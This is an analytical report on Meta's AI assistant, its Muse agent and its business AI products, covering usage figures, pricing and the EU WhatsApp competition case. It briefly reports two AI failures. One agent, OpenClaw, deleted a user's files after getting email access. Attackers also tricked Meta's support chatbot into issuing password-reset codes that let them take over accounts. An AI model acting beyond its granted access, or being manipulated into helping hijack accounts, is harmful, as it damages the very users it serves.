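### Meta AI before and after Muse Spark

Meta AI is a good test of reach without a leading model, because it ran on Llama models until April 2026. In July 2024 Zuckerberg expected it to become the world's most used AI assistant by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2024). Since then Meta has reported its progress in several different units:

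| Date | What Meta reported | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Almost 1 billion | People who used Meta AI in a month |
| October 2025 | More than 1 billion | People who used Meta AI in a month |
| April 2026 | Double-digit percentage rise after Muse Spark | Sessions per user |
| July 2026 | 60% rise since Muse Spark | People who used Meta AI in a day |

The October 2025 figure comes from a summary of that month's investor call, *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The figure for the rise in sessions comes from VectorShift.

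A monthly count is a weak measure of how useful an assistant is, because someone who asked it a question every morning counted the same as someone who tried it once while looking for a friend's name. The daily count is a better measure, but Meta gave only the percentage increase. A 60% rise could mean going from 100 million people to 160 million, or from 300 million to 480 million.

The separate Meta AI app shows the limits of reach more clearly, because people had to choose to install it. *Meta AI App Jumps from No. 57 to No. 5* notes that the app had struggled for downloads although billions of people used Meta's other apps. The app made that jump in the US App Store in the days after Muse Spark's release on 8 April. US visits to Meta AI's website also reached a record that day, more than 570% above the average of the previous 30 days, according to Sensor Tower figures in BusinessGhana's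 *Meta AI app climbs to No 5 on the App Store*.

Meta had as much reach in March 2026 as in April, so the jump suggests that the old models had been holding the assistant back. Meta also rebuilt the assistant when it changed the model, so a better design may explain part of the rise, and any big launch attracts curious people. But in late July, more than three months after the launch, Zuckerberg told investors that daily use was still growing quickly from week to week, which curiosity alone probably can't explain.

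Even with a mediocre model, Meta's reach got about a billion people to use the assistant at least occasionally, but getting many more of them to use it on a given day required a better model.

### What the Muse agent does

Meta AI mostly answers questions, whereas the Muse agent carries out tasks. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, the date on its *Introducing Muse* (2026). Veiga's October report for the Associated Press put the launch in August, but this looks like a mistake, since the AP covered the launch on 8 September in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026).

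At first the agent was open only to adults in the United States, who could message it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It can book travel, send emails, fill out forms and negotiate. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it can make suggestions without being asked, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

Each agent runs on its own virtual machine, which works like a separate computer inside Meta's data centres and has its own browser. Suppose Omar asks his agent to find him a cheaper phone plan. Based on Meta's description, it would work roughly as follows:

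1. Omar connects his email account and lets the agent read his messages but not send any.
2. The agent finds his recent bills and tries to open the phone company's website. A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, checks everything that the first one tries to send to the internet. It can allow the action, block it or ask Omar.
3. The agent logs in with Omar's password, which the machine keeps in secure storage. The agent can use the password but can't see it.
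4. It finds a plan that costs less and asks Omar before buying it.
5. To pay, it uses Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once, so the phone company never receives Omar's real one.
6. Omar can check a record of everything the agent has done and plans to do.

Users can limit a permission they give Meta's agent to one task, service, transaction or period of time, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. The agent asks about sensitive actions but goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised, because Meta's executives worried that people asked about every step would start approving requests without reading them.

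This seems a sensible compromise, but it relies on the software to recognise which actions are sensitive. As an example of what can go wrong with agents, Axios reported that a different one, OpenClaw, deleted files from the computer of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email.

Meta's reach also can't make other companies accept the agent. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A popular agent may meet more resistance than an obscure one, because it sends other websites more automated traffic.

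The Muse agent has no ads, and Meta says it does not share the agent's conversations with its ad systems, although it does share many Meta AI conversations with them. Most people can use the agent for free. Subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month.

### Ten million accounts

On 21 October 2026, Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. The agent was not yet available in other countries, where more than nine in ten of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users live, so comparing the number of accounts with that total (about 0.3%) is misleading.

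Meta doesn't publish a current number of users for the two countries. It last gave one for Facebook at the end of 2023, when about 205 million people there used Facebook each day. The number who use any of Meta's apps must be higher, but is unlikely to be much above 300 million, roughly the number of adults in the two countries. This gives a range:

- With 205 million users: 10 ÷ 205 = 4.9%.
- With 300 million users: 10 ÷ 300 = 3.3%.

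So after six weeks, between one in 30 and one in 20 of Meta's users in the two countries had set up an account. This is more than ten times the share calculated from the worldwide total.

Zuckerberg told investors that about 25% of the people who had set up the agent used it every day, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). That matches an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower, which put daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October, or about 1% of Meta's daily users in the two countries. The 25% may fall, because many of the accounts were only days or weeks old and people often lose interest in new apps.

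The number of weekly users depends heavily on how a user is defined. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from a few weeks after the launch. More than 4 million people used the agent in some way each week, but only a little over 3 million gave it at least one prompt, so roughly a quarter of weekly users had not asked it for anything.

Meta also had to advertise heavily to get this far. *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) described a fairly slow start three days after the launch. By Sensor Tower's count, US downloads on all phones then passed 10 million within 40 days, an average of about 250,000 a day. Meta used an estimated 23% of its advertising spending to promote the agent in September and 39% in October. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) notes that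 these shares don't show how many dollars Meta spent. Even so, they suggest that placement inside Meta's apps was not enough on its own, and that some of the 10 million downloads came from advertising any rich company could buy.

There is much less evidence about payment. Meta has not said how many people subscribe. Zuckerberg said demand for shopping through the agent was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. He also said Meta would charge businesses a fee when the agent helped complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Сизов adds that over a quarter of the engaged users who bought something spent more than $200 per purchase on average.

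Those are large purchases, but Meta would receive only a small part of each sale. If it took 3% of a $200 sale, it would earn $6. If its apps earn, say, $300 a year per person, matching that would take 50 such purchases per person each year, or nearly one a week. Zuckerberg's hope of earning more than the apps do therefore presumably depends on subscriptions too, or on people letting the agent do most of their shopping.

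### How Meta compares with ChatGPT, Gemini and Dots

Companies choose the user figures that suit them, so few can be compared directly. In October 2025, when Meta AI had more than 1 billion monthly users, OpenAI reported 800 million *weekly* users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Every weekly user is also a monthly user, so ChatGPT had at least 800 million monthly users and may well have had more than Meta AI.

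OpenAI reached that number without owning a social network. Google could promote Gemini through its search engine and Android phones, but Gemini still had fewer users than ChatGPT. Reach helps, but it didn't determine which assistant people preferred.

Downloads in an app's first 40 days offer a closer comparison. These are Sensor Tower's US estimates, from IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026):

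| App | US downloads in the first 40 days |
|---|---|
| Muse agent | 10.2 million |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 million |
| Grok | 0.5 million |
| Claude | 0.2 million |

Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads that quickly. Most were games, and one was Threads, which Meta had also promoted through its other apps. But the table's comparison with ChatGPT favours the Muse agent, because OpenAI released ChatGPT's iPhone app in May 2023, six months after the website and two months before the Android app. Many people were already using ChatGPT without an app, and Android users couldn't download one. ChatGPT also had more downloads worldwide in its first 40 days, about 15 million, though it was available in more countries.

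Retention, the share of people who return to an app after a given time, is better evidence of quality because a company can't simply buy it with ads. In the United States, 30% of the Muse agent's users returned after seven days and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for competing AI apps (Ammon News, *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days*, 2026). This is a strong result, especially since heavy advertising tends to attract people who are only mildly interested. However, unlike ordinary chatbots, the agent contacts people when it finishes a task or needs approval, which gives them a reason to open the app again.

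Some apps with much less reach have very committed users. In August 2026, the most active tenth of Grok's users spent more time in its app than the most active tenth of ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI users spent in theirs, according to the research firm Apptopia.

OpenAI's Dots are the closest match to the Muse agent, since they also browse the web, send emails and buy things for their users. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them to people paying $20 a month in December, according to Fortune. It does not appear to have published how many people use them. Dots probably have far fewer users than an agent that is free to use, but all of those users are paying customers. A fair comparison would need the number of Muse agent subscribers, which Meta has not disclosed.

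### WhatsApp and the competition authorities

Meta can also use its control of WhatsApp to keep competitors out, though European regulators have intervened. OpenAI and others used to offer their chatbots in WhatsApp through its business API, which lets companies exchange messages with their customers. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant, starting in January 2026. A shop could still use an AI agent to answer its customers.

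Italy's competition authority acted first. In July 2025 it opened a case over Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while it investigated.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case that month. Meta tried to settle by letting competitors back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, found the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in place before October 2025.

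The order is an interim measure, meant to prevent damage to competition before the Commission decides whether Meta broke the law. The Commission had not used one since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission feared that AI was developing so fast that some companies might have to leave the market before an ordinary investigation ended.

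Meta announced that it would appeal the order, calling it "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Meta had also argued that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that chatbots put technical pressure on the system, and that the fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

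Meta's argument is reasonable for OpenAI, since ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users mostly through its own website and app. It is much weaker for an unknown start-up, which may depend on being available where people already send messages. Zuckerberg told investors in July that WhatsApp was where people used Meta AI most, and that messaging apps would become "increasingly important" as people dealt with more agents. Access to WhatsApp can be valuable to competitors without being essential, but it is hard to see why Meta would exclude them if access made little difference.

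Meta's complaint about paying businesses is partly fair, because WhatsApp costs money to run and a busy chatbot sends many messages. However, the order restores free "service messages", which are replies to someone who wrote first, and ordinary businesses generally didn't pay for those under the earlier terms either. A moderate fee based on the cost of the messages might have been better than a ban or free access, but the Commission concluded that Meta's fee was not moderate.

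The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. No court appears to have ruled on Meta's appeal yet.

Even with free access to WhatsApp, competitors' assistants appear as contacts that a person has to find and message, while Meta AI has its own button. The order also applies only in the EU. Meta opened the Muse agent to people there on 7 December 2026 (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026), so the agent will have to compete with assistants that can use WhatsApp for free.

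## What does Meta sell to businesses, and who uses it?

Almost everything businesses buy from Meta is still advertising. Since June 2026 the company has also offered them a coding tool, paid access to the Muse models, and an agent that answers their customers. In September it created a unit, the Meta Enterprise Platform, to sell all of these. More than a million businesses use the agент every week. But the new revenue probably appears in a line of Meta's accounts that came to only $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and most of that came from older products. Ads brought in $63.1 billion in the same quarter.

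| Product | Available since | Typical buyer | How Meta charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Agent | June 2026 | A shop or service firm that deals with customers by message | Free at first, then subscriptions and fees based on use |
| Business Agent Platform | July 2026 | A large company that wants its own agent with its own rules | Subscriptions and fees based on use |
| Meta Model API | July 2026 | Developers who build Muse into other software | By the token |
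| Muse Code | August 2026 | Programmers | Subscription |

### An agent that answers customers

Meta launched Business Agent on 3 June at a WhatsApp conference in London. It works in WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta began adding it to Instagram that summer. The agent answers common questions in the business's own tone, identifies enquiries likely to lead to a sale, and passes difficult ones to staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026), a Reuters story. Older bots mostly followed fixed rules. Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, wanted the new agent to "complete the payment, to process the booking, to place the order".

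By July, Meta was also developing features for business owners. The agent would review overnight conversations and summarize what customers had asked for, and later it would suggest ways to grow. Zuckerberg told investors he eventually wanted a "business-in-a-box" that could help someone start and run a whole company on Meta's platforms.

Large companies need more control over an agent than a small shop does, because an agent that invents a discount could offer it thousands of times before anyone notices. Meta announced the Business Agent Platform for large companies in June and introduced it in July. A company can use it to build its own agent, set rules for what the agent may do, and measure the results. The platform starts with WhatsApp, but BNN Bloomberg reported that Meta also wanted companies to use it for agents that manage their operations elsewhere.

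Business Agent was free at launch, with paid subscriptions planned for the following months. In July, Zuckerberg described a mix of subscriptions and volume-based pricing. He expected Meta to price more of these products like its ads, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". Meta can't rely on its existing message fees, because most of an agent's messages are replies to customers who wrote first, and businesses generally don't pay for those.

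Charging for results moves the risk to Meta. Suppose a conversation costs Meta 4 cents in computing and one in 20 ends in a sale. Meta spends 80 cents per sale and has to charge more than that to make a profit. If too few conversations end in a sale, Meta loses money, so it has a good reason to improve the agent. Deciding what counts as a result is difficult. A customer who had already chosen a car and only needed somewhere to pay would probably have bought it anyway, so the business may not want to pay Meta for that sale.

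Zuckerberg also hopes this pricing will let Meta run "an efficient auction over our compute". When computing power is scarce, Meta could give it first to the conversations businesses value most, much as it gives ad space to the most valuable ads.

### From a message to a booking at Movida

Movida, one of Brazil's largest car-rental companies, has nearly 400 locations and uses a Business Agent to take bookings on WhatsApp. Susan Li described the results on the July call, as Meta's transcript records. Customers choose a car, get a price and pay in a single conversation, and returning customers can finish in as few as three messages. A booking might work roughly like this, with an invented customer:

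1. Clara, who has rented from Movida before, writes that she needs a small car in Recife from Friday to Monday.
2. The agent picks out the place, the dates and the type of car. It checks which cars are free and what they cost, then offers her two.
3. Clara chooses the cheaper one. The agent already has her details from last time, so it sends her the total and asks her to confirm.
4. Clara confirms in her third message. The agent takes the payment, records the booking and sends her a confirmation.

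The language model interprets what Clara wants and writes the replies, but the prices and the list of available cars have to come from Movida's own systems. Movida also has to decide what the agent may do without human approval. For example, Movida could forbid the agent to offer discounts and have a person take over whenever a customer reports an accident.

Movida reported taking 44% more bookings per day through WhatsApp over one month than in the same period a year earlier. The agent handled 85% of the conversations without human help.

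The 44% is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts only WhatsApp bookings. If Clara would otherwise have booked on Movida's website, her WhatsApp booking adds no revenue. Movida may also have been growing anyway, and Meta presumably chose one of its best cases for an investor call. A better test would be to offer the agent to a random half of customers and compare the two groups' total bookings across all channels.

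The 85% is more convincing because it describes what the agent did and doesn't depend on a comparison with last year. It also suggests a large saving. If Movida's staff used to answer every WhatsApp message, and conversations grew as fast as bookings, then for every 100 conversations a year earlier there would now be 144. Staff would handle about 22 of them (0.15 × 144), so their workload would have fallen by 78%. The real saving is probably smaller, because Movida may already have had a simpler bot, and some of the customers in the 85% may have given up.

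### Access to the models

The Model API is for companies that want to build their own products. Meta opened it as a public preview on 9 July 2026, alongside a new model (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, this was the first time Meta had charged for access to its models. Meta told Axios that it considered the price attractive for what the model could do (*Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version*, 2026).

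Meta soon also put Muse Spark on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. At first this was only for developers in the United States, but Meta later opened its preview to more countries.

The table compares Meta's prices with the closest prices available for competitors, in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Meta's model | Price | Competitors |
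|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 / $20.00 | GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5: about the same |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $4.25 | Median for models similar to Muse Spark 1.1: $2.00 / $10.00 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5: the same |

The comparison for Wonder comes from SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story, so it is only a rough guide. If it is right, Meta is no longer competing on price at the top of its range. In July it charged well below the median for a second-tier model, but in October it charged roughly as much for Wonder as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, a considerably stronger model.

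For Ember requests of more than 200,000 input tokens, Meta charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, three times the normal rates, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). The higher rates affect anyone who wants to feed in whole archives, but hardly affect a customer-service agent.

To see what these prices mean for a business, suppose a developer builds an agent like Movida's, and that it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in each conversation. Without any discount for repeated text, one conversation would cost:

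- **Muse Wonder:** 20,000 × $4 ÷ 1 million + 1,000 × $20 ÷ 1 million = 10 cents.
- **Muse Spark 1.3:** 2.5 cents + 0.4 cents = about 3 cents.
- **Muse Ember:** 0.2 cents + 0.05 cents = 0.25 cents.

A car-rental company would barely notice 10 cents on a booking worth $100, so it should choose whichever model makes the fewest mistakes. A shop that sells $3 phone cases and gets ten questions for every sale would spend $1 per sale on Wonder and 2.5 cents on Ember. For businesses like the phone-case shop, Ember is probably the most important model Meta has released.

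Meta also sells more specialised services, such as Muse Voice Transcribe, which turns speech into text as someone talks. It costs $0.18 an hour, according to Meta's developer site, so a call centre could transcribe 1,000 hours of calls for $180.

*Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* also lists a "Contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3 for $0.10 and $0.20, more than 90% below the standard price. The name suggests that these customers let Meta learn from what they send, but that is a guess. If so, Meta is using the discount to buy examples of office and programming work, which its social networks don't provide. Many developers might accept those terms for a hobby project, but a hospital or a bank probably couldn't.

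Businesses can also get a Muse model from companies other than Meta. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, five hosting companies, including Together, Fireworks and Nebius, offered it immediately. All five charged $1.25 and $4.25, the same as Meta charges for the newer Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Hosts of the same open model usually compete on price, so these five may have agreed their prices with Meta or copied Meta's on the first day. At equal prices, the main reasons to choose a host over Meta are to adapt the model or to keep data off Meta's servers.

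### Muse Code

Muse Code is Meta's coding agent. Programmers install it with a single command and can then give it tasks such as finding a bug or adding a feature.

Muse Code is also the only way to use Muse Wonder Full, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Meta's strongest model is therefore not available through its API, which is an odd choice for a company that wants large customers. Meta may not have had enough computers to offer the bigger model to everyone. It may also have wanted to give programmers a reason to try Muse Code, which entered the market much later than Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

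Meta has published far less about who uses the API and Muse Code than about who uses the agents. In July, a few weeks after the API launched, Li told investors that Meta was "encouraged by the initial results" but gave no numbers.

### The Meta Enterprise Platform

On 28 September 2026, Zuckerberg announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a unit responsible for selling Muse and Meta's other AI tools to companies. Its stated purpose is "to help businesses use AI to grow" (Meta, 2026). Estrada (2026) describes the plan as combining Meta's models, business products, APIs, and agents in its messaging and social apps. In October, Zuckerberg also included Muse Code in the plan and said companies would be able to buy subscriptions to use the Muse agent at work.

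Zuckerberg called the platform Meta's "next major pillar" (Dina, 2026). He wants it to spread the fixed cost of training over more customers, while Li hoped it would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream". Advertisers can cut their budgets within days when the economy weakens, but a company that has built a model into its software tends to keep paying every month. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, so it has more reason than most companies to want recurring income.

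The new unit's head, Chirantan "CJ" Desai, left as chief executive of MongoDB, which sells database software to businesses, after less than a year. He had previously held senior jobs at the software companies ServiceNow and Cloudflare. MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27% on the news, according to Dina. The fall probably reflects alarm at losing a chief executive so soon as well as a high opinion of Desai. Still, he has spent much of his career selling software to large companies, which few of Meta's other leaders have done.

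Desai is Chief Enterprise Platform Officer and reports directly to Zuckerberg, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Chirantan Desai?* (2026). He doesn't work for Alexandr Wang, but he depends on Wang's division for the models he sells. Because he is at Wang's level, he can argue for what customers want, such as a strong model in the API. But the two men will compete for computers, which Wang needs for training and Desai needs for customers. Zuckerberg will presumably have to settle those arguments.

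The platform has had little time to sell anything. Meta has released and priced several models since the announcement, including Muse Wonder in October and Muse Ember in November, but Wang's division would probably have released these anyway. Large companies signing and renewing contracts would be a better sign of progress. Movida, Meta's most detailed example, had its agent before Desai arrived.

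Estrada reported that Li told investors in October the opportunity would "develop over multiple years" and that Meta would increase its investment as customers showed demand. This plan is much more cautious than Meta's approach to data centres, which it is building well before it knows what it will use them for. Waiting for demand limits Meta's losses if companies aren't interested. But large companies often want to see support staff, security reviews and a record of reliability before they buy, so Meta may have to spend some of the money before the demand appears.

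In the longer run, Zuckerberg wants to connect the business products with the consumer ones. In April 2026 he told investors that personal and business agents would "work together to form an ecosystem", according to AllMind's *META Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Clara's Muse agent could then ask several car-rental companies' agents for prices and book the cheapest while she was at work. Movida might get more bookings this way, but it would find it harder to charge more than its competitors, because an agent can easily compare ten offers.

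### How many businesses use the agents

On a call in July 2026, Zuckerberg said that more than 1 million businesses were using the agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. He also said that hundreds of millions of small businesses were on Meta's platforms. If that means at least 200 million, about 0.5% or less used an agent each week.

This comparison is a little unfair, since many of those businesses are probably one person with a Facebook page and few messages to answer. A better comparison is with Meta's AI tools for making ads, which more than 9 million small businesses were using. The agents had about a ninth as many users, but the ad tools had been available for longer and came with ads that businesses were already buying.

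The figure is also weak evidence of growth after the launch. Meta had already reported more than 1 million businesses on the earlier chatbot versions when it introduced Business Agent in June, so many of July's users may have moved over from the older product. According to AllMind's transcript of the April call, Zuckerberg said weekly conversations with the test version had already grown tenfold since the start of the year. He gave no starting number, and a tenfold rise is much easier to achieve with a small test than with a finished product.

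The count of a million also gives a business that answers one question a week the same weight as Movida. Because Business Agent was free at first, the count shows that businesses wanted to try it, but not that they would pay for it.

### How much they pay

Meta doesn't publish its revenue from selling AI to businesses. The closest figure is its apps' "other revenue", which excludes ads. Li attributed it mainly to paid messages on WhatsApp and to subscriptions. The latest figures come from Eastmoney's translation of the October call, and the 2025 figures come from PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025).

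| Quarter | Other revenue | Growth over a year | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $0.69 billion | 59% | $50.1 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $1.0 billion | 73% | $59.4 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $1.1 billion | 59% | $63.1 billion |

Other revenue is growing more than twice as fast as advertising, but from such a small base that it makes little difference to Meta. In the year to the third quarter, quarterly other revenue rose by about $0.4 billion, while quarterly advertising revenue rose by $13 billion.

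Nearly all of the money from the first $1 billion quarter must have come from older products, so it does not show early success in selling AI. The quarter ended on 30 June, nine days before the API opened, and Business Agent had been available for less than a month and was free. The older products include notices and offers that businesses pay to send on WhatsApp. They also include Meta Verified, a subscription that gives a verified badge to people as well as businesses, so some of the customers are not businesses.

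Other revenue rose by about $100 million from the second quarter to the third. If this line includes all sales of the API, Muse Code and business agents, and revenue from older products didn't fall, these new products together earned at most about $100 million in the third quarter. The real figure is probably well below that, because paid messaging was also growing and the line presumably includes subscriptions to the Muse agent.

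The line may also exclude part of the agents' value to Meta. Businesses can buy ads that open a WhatsApp conversation. If an agent turns more of those conversations into sales, the business has a reason to buy more ads, and Meta would record that benefit as advertising revenue.

Meta already makes most of its money from AI for businesses in this indirect way. Advantage+, its set of tools for automating ad campaigns, chooses the audience and placement and divides the budget. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue through Advantage+ was running at more than $75 billion a year, nearly a third of all Meta's advertising revenue. Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that used to set up each campaign by hand, got 13% more purchases after it switched. Most of the $75 billion would presumably have gone to Meta's ads without the automation, so the figure overstates what the AI adds.

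If a million businesses each paid Meta $20 a month for an agent, it would earn $60 million a quarter, about 0.1% of its advertising revenue. To earn a tenth of its advertising revenue, or $6.3 billion a quarter, it would need 100 million businesses paying about $21 a month each, or a million paying about $2,100. There are enough small businesses to supply 100 million customers, but most have never bought software of this kind. Finding a million customers at the higher price would require the large companies that Meta hired Desai to win.

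## Do Meta's data and reach help it win business customers?

Meta's data and reach help it sell to businesses that find and serve their customers on its apps. They help much less in selling coding tools and office agents, because the companies that buy those care mostly about the model's quality, the safety of their data, and how well the product works with their other software. Meta's advantage is therefore smallest with the large companies it hired Desai to win.

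### The argument for an advantage

Desai made the optimistic case himself when he joined. Dina (2026), in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, quotes a LinkedIn post in which he wrote that Meta had "a rare advantage". His reasons were Meta's AI technology and its existing relationships with hundreds of millions of businesses, millions of which advertise. Every leading lab has models, infrastructure and agents, so the argument depends on the businesses. It goes roughly like this:

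1. Meta already deals with a huge number of businesses, so it can offer them AI without having to find them first.
2. Those businesses' customers already use Meta's apps, so an agent can talk to them there.
3. Meta can often see whether an ad or a conversation led to a sale, so it can improve its agents and charge for results.
4. Therefore, Meta has an advantage over other labs in selling AI to businesses.

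The three premises are largely true, but the conclusion follows only if businesses mainly want AI to help them sell to consumers. Many want it for other work, such as debugging programs or checking contracts, and having customers on WhatsApp doesn't help with that. In a large company, the people who buy Instagram ads probably don't choose the coding tools.

Zuckerberg made a similar distinction on the July 2026 call. According to Meta's transcript, he thought agents that talk to customers "should be quite a natural opportunity", but he expected that Meta would have to learn how to sell coding and productivity tools.

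The two could still be connected. The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg suggested that Meta hoped to use its apps' reach to persuade companies to bring their ads and other work together. For example, Movida might like its booking agent enough to buy one for its accountants later. This is plausible, but Meta has not yet given an example of a company that has done so.

Susan Li instead told investors in October that "traditional enterprise companies" did not have the market "locked down", and that some of the leading companies had not existed a few years earlier, Estrada reports. This is a good reason to think Meta can still enter the market. But if new companies with good models could win business customers without a social network, Meta's social network probably won't decide whether it wins them too.

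### A shop that sells through WhatsApp

Suppose Rosa sells second-hand bicycles. She buys Instagram ads that open a WhatsApp chat, and she loses sales because she can't answer at night. She needs a tool that she can set up without hiring anyone, and that replies quickly, gives correct prices and takes payment.

Meta's reach is very useful because her customers already message her on WhatsApp, and she can turn on Business Agent in an app she uses every day. Suppose $500 of ads brings her 200 conversations and 10 sales, or $50 per sale. If the agent's night-time replies produce three more sales, her ad cost per sale falls to about $38. That gives her a good reason to buy more ads, which earns Meta more even if it charges little for the agent.

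Meta's data is useful too. If Rosa reports her sales to Meta, it can learn which people are likely to buy a bicycle and show them her next ad. An outside supplier could see the conversation and the sale, but not what the buyer had been watching on Instagram the week before.

However, much of this advantage isn't exclusive to Meta. The WhatsApp terms that shut out general-purpose chatbots still let a shop use another company's agent to answer its customers, so a competitor could offer Rosa one built on Claude or GPT. For a one-person shop, the convenience of Meta's agent may outweigh a difference in quality. A company like Movida has staff who can compare suppliers, and enough bookings for a small difference to matter.

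Rosa also needs an agent that strangers can't trick. The security firm Malwarebytes reported that hackers had got into mostly dormant Instagram accounts by asking Meta's customer service chatbot to reset the passwords. They used software that made them appear to be in the account holder's area, and the chatbot, which had no proper way to check who was asking, gave them a one-time code. Meta fixed the problem, but a shop's agent that can issue refunds could have the same weakness. Because Meta supplies similar agents to so many businesses, one flaw could affect many of them at once.

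Even so, Meta's case is strongest with shops like Rosa's. But these customers pay the least, so Meta would need an enormous number of them.

### A software company choosing a coding model

Suppose a company with 60 programmers wants a coding agent. It needs a model that works well on the company's code, fits its existing tools and keeps the code confidential.

The company can test the first of these fairly directly, in a way that doesn't depend on how many people use Instagram. It could take 100 bugs that its programmers have already fixed, give each model the code from before the fix, and run its usual tests on the results. Its programmers could then review the changes that pass without knowing which model wrote them.

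Price matters less than it might seem. Suppose each programmer's agent reads 100 million tokens a month and writes 4 million, that a programmer costs the company $12,000 a month, and that there is no discount for repeated text:

- **Muse Spark 1.3:** 100 × $1.25 + 4 × $4.25 = $142 a month.
- **A model priced like Muse Wonder:** 100 × $4 + 4 × $20 = $480 a month.
- **Difference:** $338, or 2.8% of the cost of a programmer.

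So the more expensive model is worth buying if it saves each programmer about four and a half hours a month more than the cheaper one. These figures are invented, and the answer would change if one model used far more tokens than the other. But the calculation shows why a company might pay for a better model even when a decent one costs less than a third as much.

Meta has a reasonable product to offer. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business*, notes that Muse Spark 1.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on five coding benchmarks and used about 25% fewer tokens than its own predecessor on coding tasks. Muse Code can also split a complex job among several subagents, with one changing the database while another updates the website. But OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's models beat Meta's on most coding tests.

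*Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) reports that Meta's API works with the toolkit developers already use for OpenAI's models. A company that has built software on OpenAI's models can test Muse by changing little more than the web address, access key and model name. This makes the API easy to try, which helps Meta as a late entrant, but customers can leave just as easily.

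Meta's social-media data contributes very little to a coding model, and the company's pricing suggests that it lacks data it needs. The reseller Opper lists three Meta models, only one of which has terms that allow training on customers' data. That model costs $0.10 and $0.20 per million tokens, the same as the "Contributor" version of Muse Spark, so the Contributor discount appears to be payment for data.

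Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, estimates that Meta gives up $1.24 per million tokens in this way. He thinks it gets examples of real reasoning much more cheaply than it could from specialist data companies. A lab that already had plenty of such examples would have little reason to discount its price by more than 90% to get them.

The company with 60 programmers would save about $7,900 a month by choosing the Contributor version over the standard one, or roughly 1% of what it pays its programmers. Few companies would let a competitor's model learn from their code for that saving. Many large customers also insist on contracts that forbid suppliers to keep their data or train on it. Tunguz writes that business contracts and security standards both require this, but the standards mostly require controls on how a company handles data.

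### Which suppliers companies have chosen

The best-known figures on this market come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic and so is not an independent source. In mid-2025 Menlo surveyed about 150 technical leaders and estimated that Anthropic had 32% of companies' use of language models through APIs, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta's Llama 9%. Buyers seemed to care more about performance than price. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

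Menlo published estimates of companies' spending in December 2025. The table combines them with the ways in which each company reaches large customers.

| Supplier | Share of spending on language models, 2025 | Main routes to large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | Direct sales and other companies' clouds |
| OpenAI | 27% | Direct sales and Microsoft's cloud |
| Google | 21% | Its own cloud and office software |
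| Meta and all others | 12% | For Meta in 2025, mostly free downloads |

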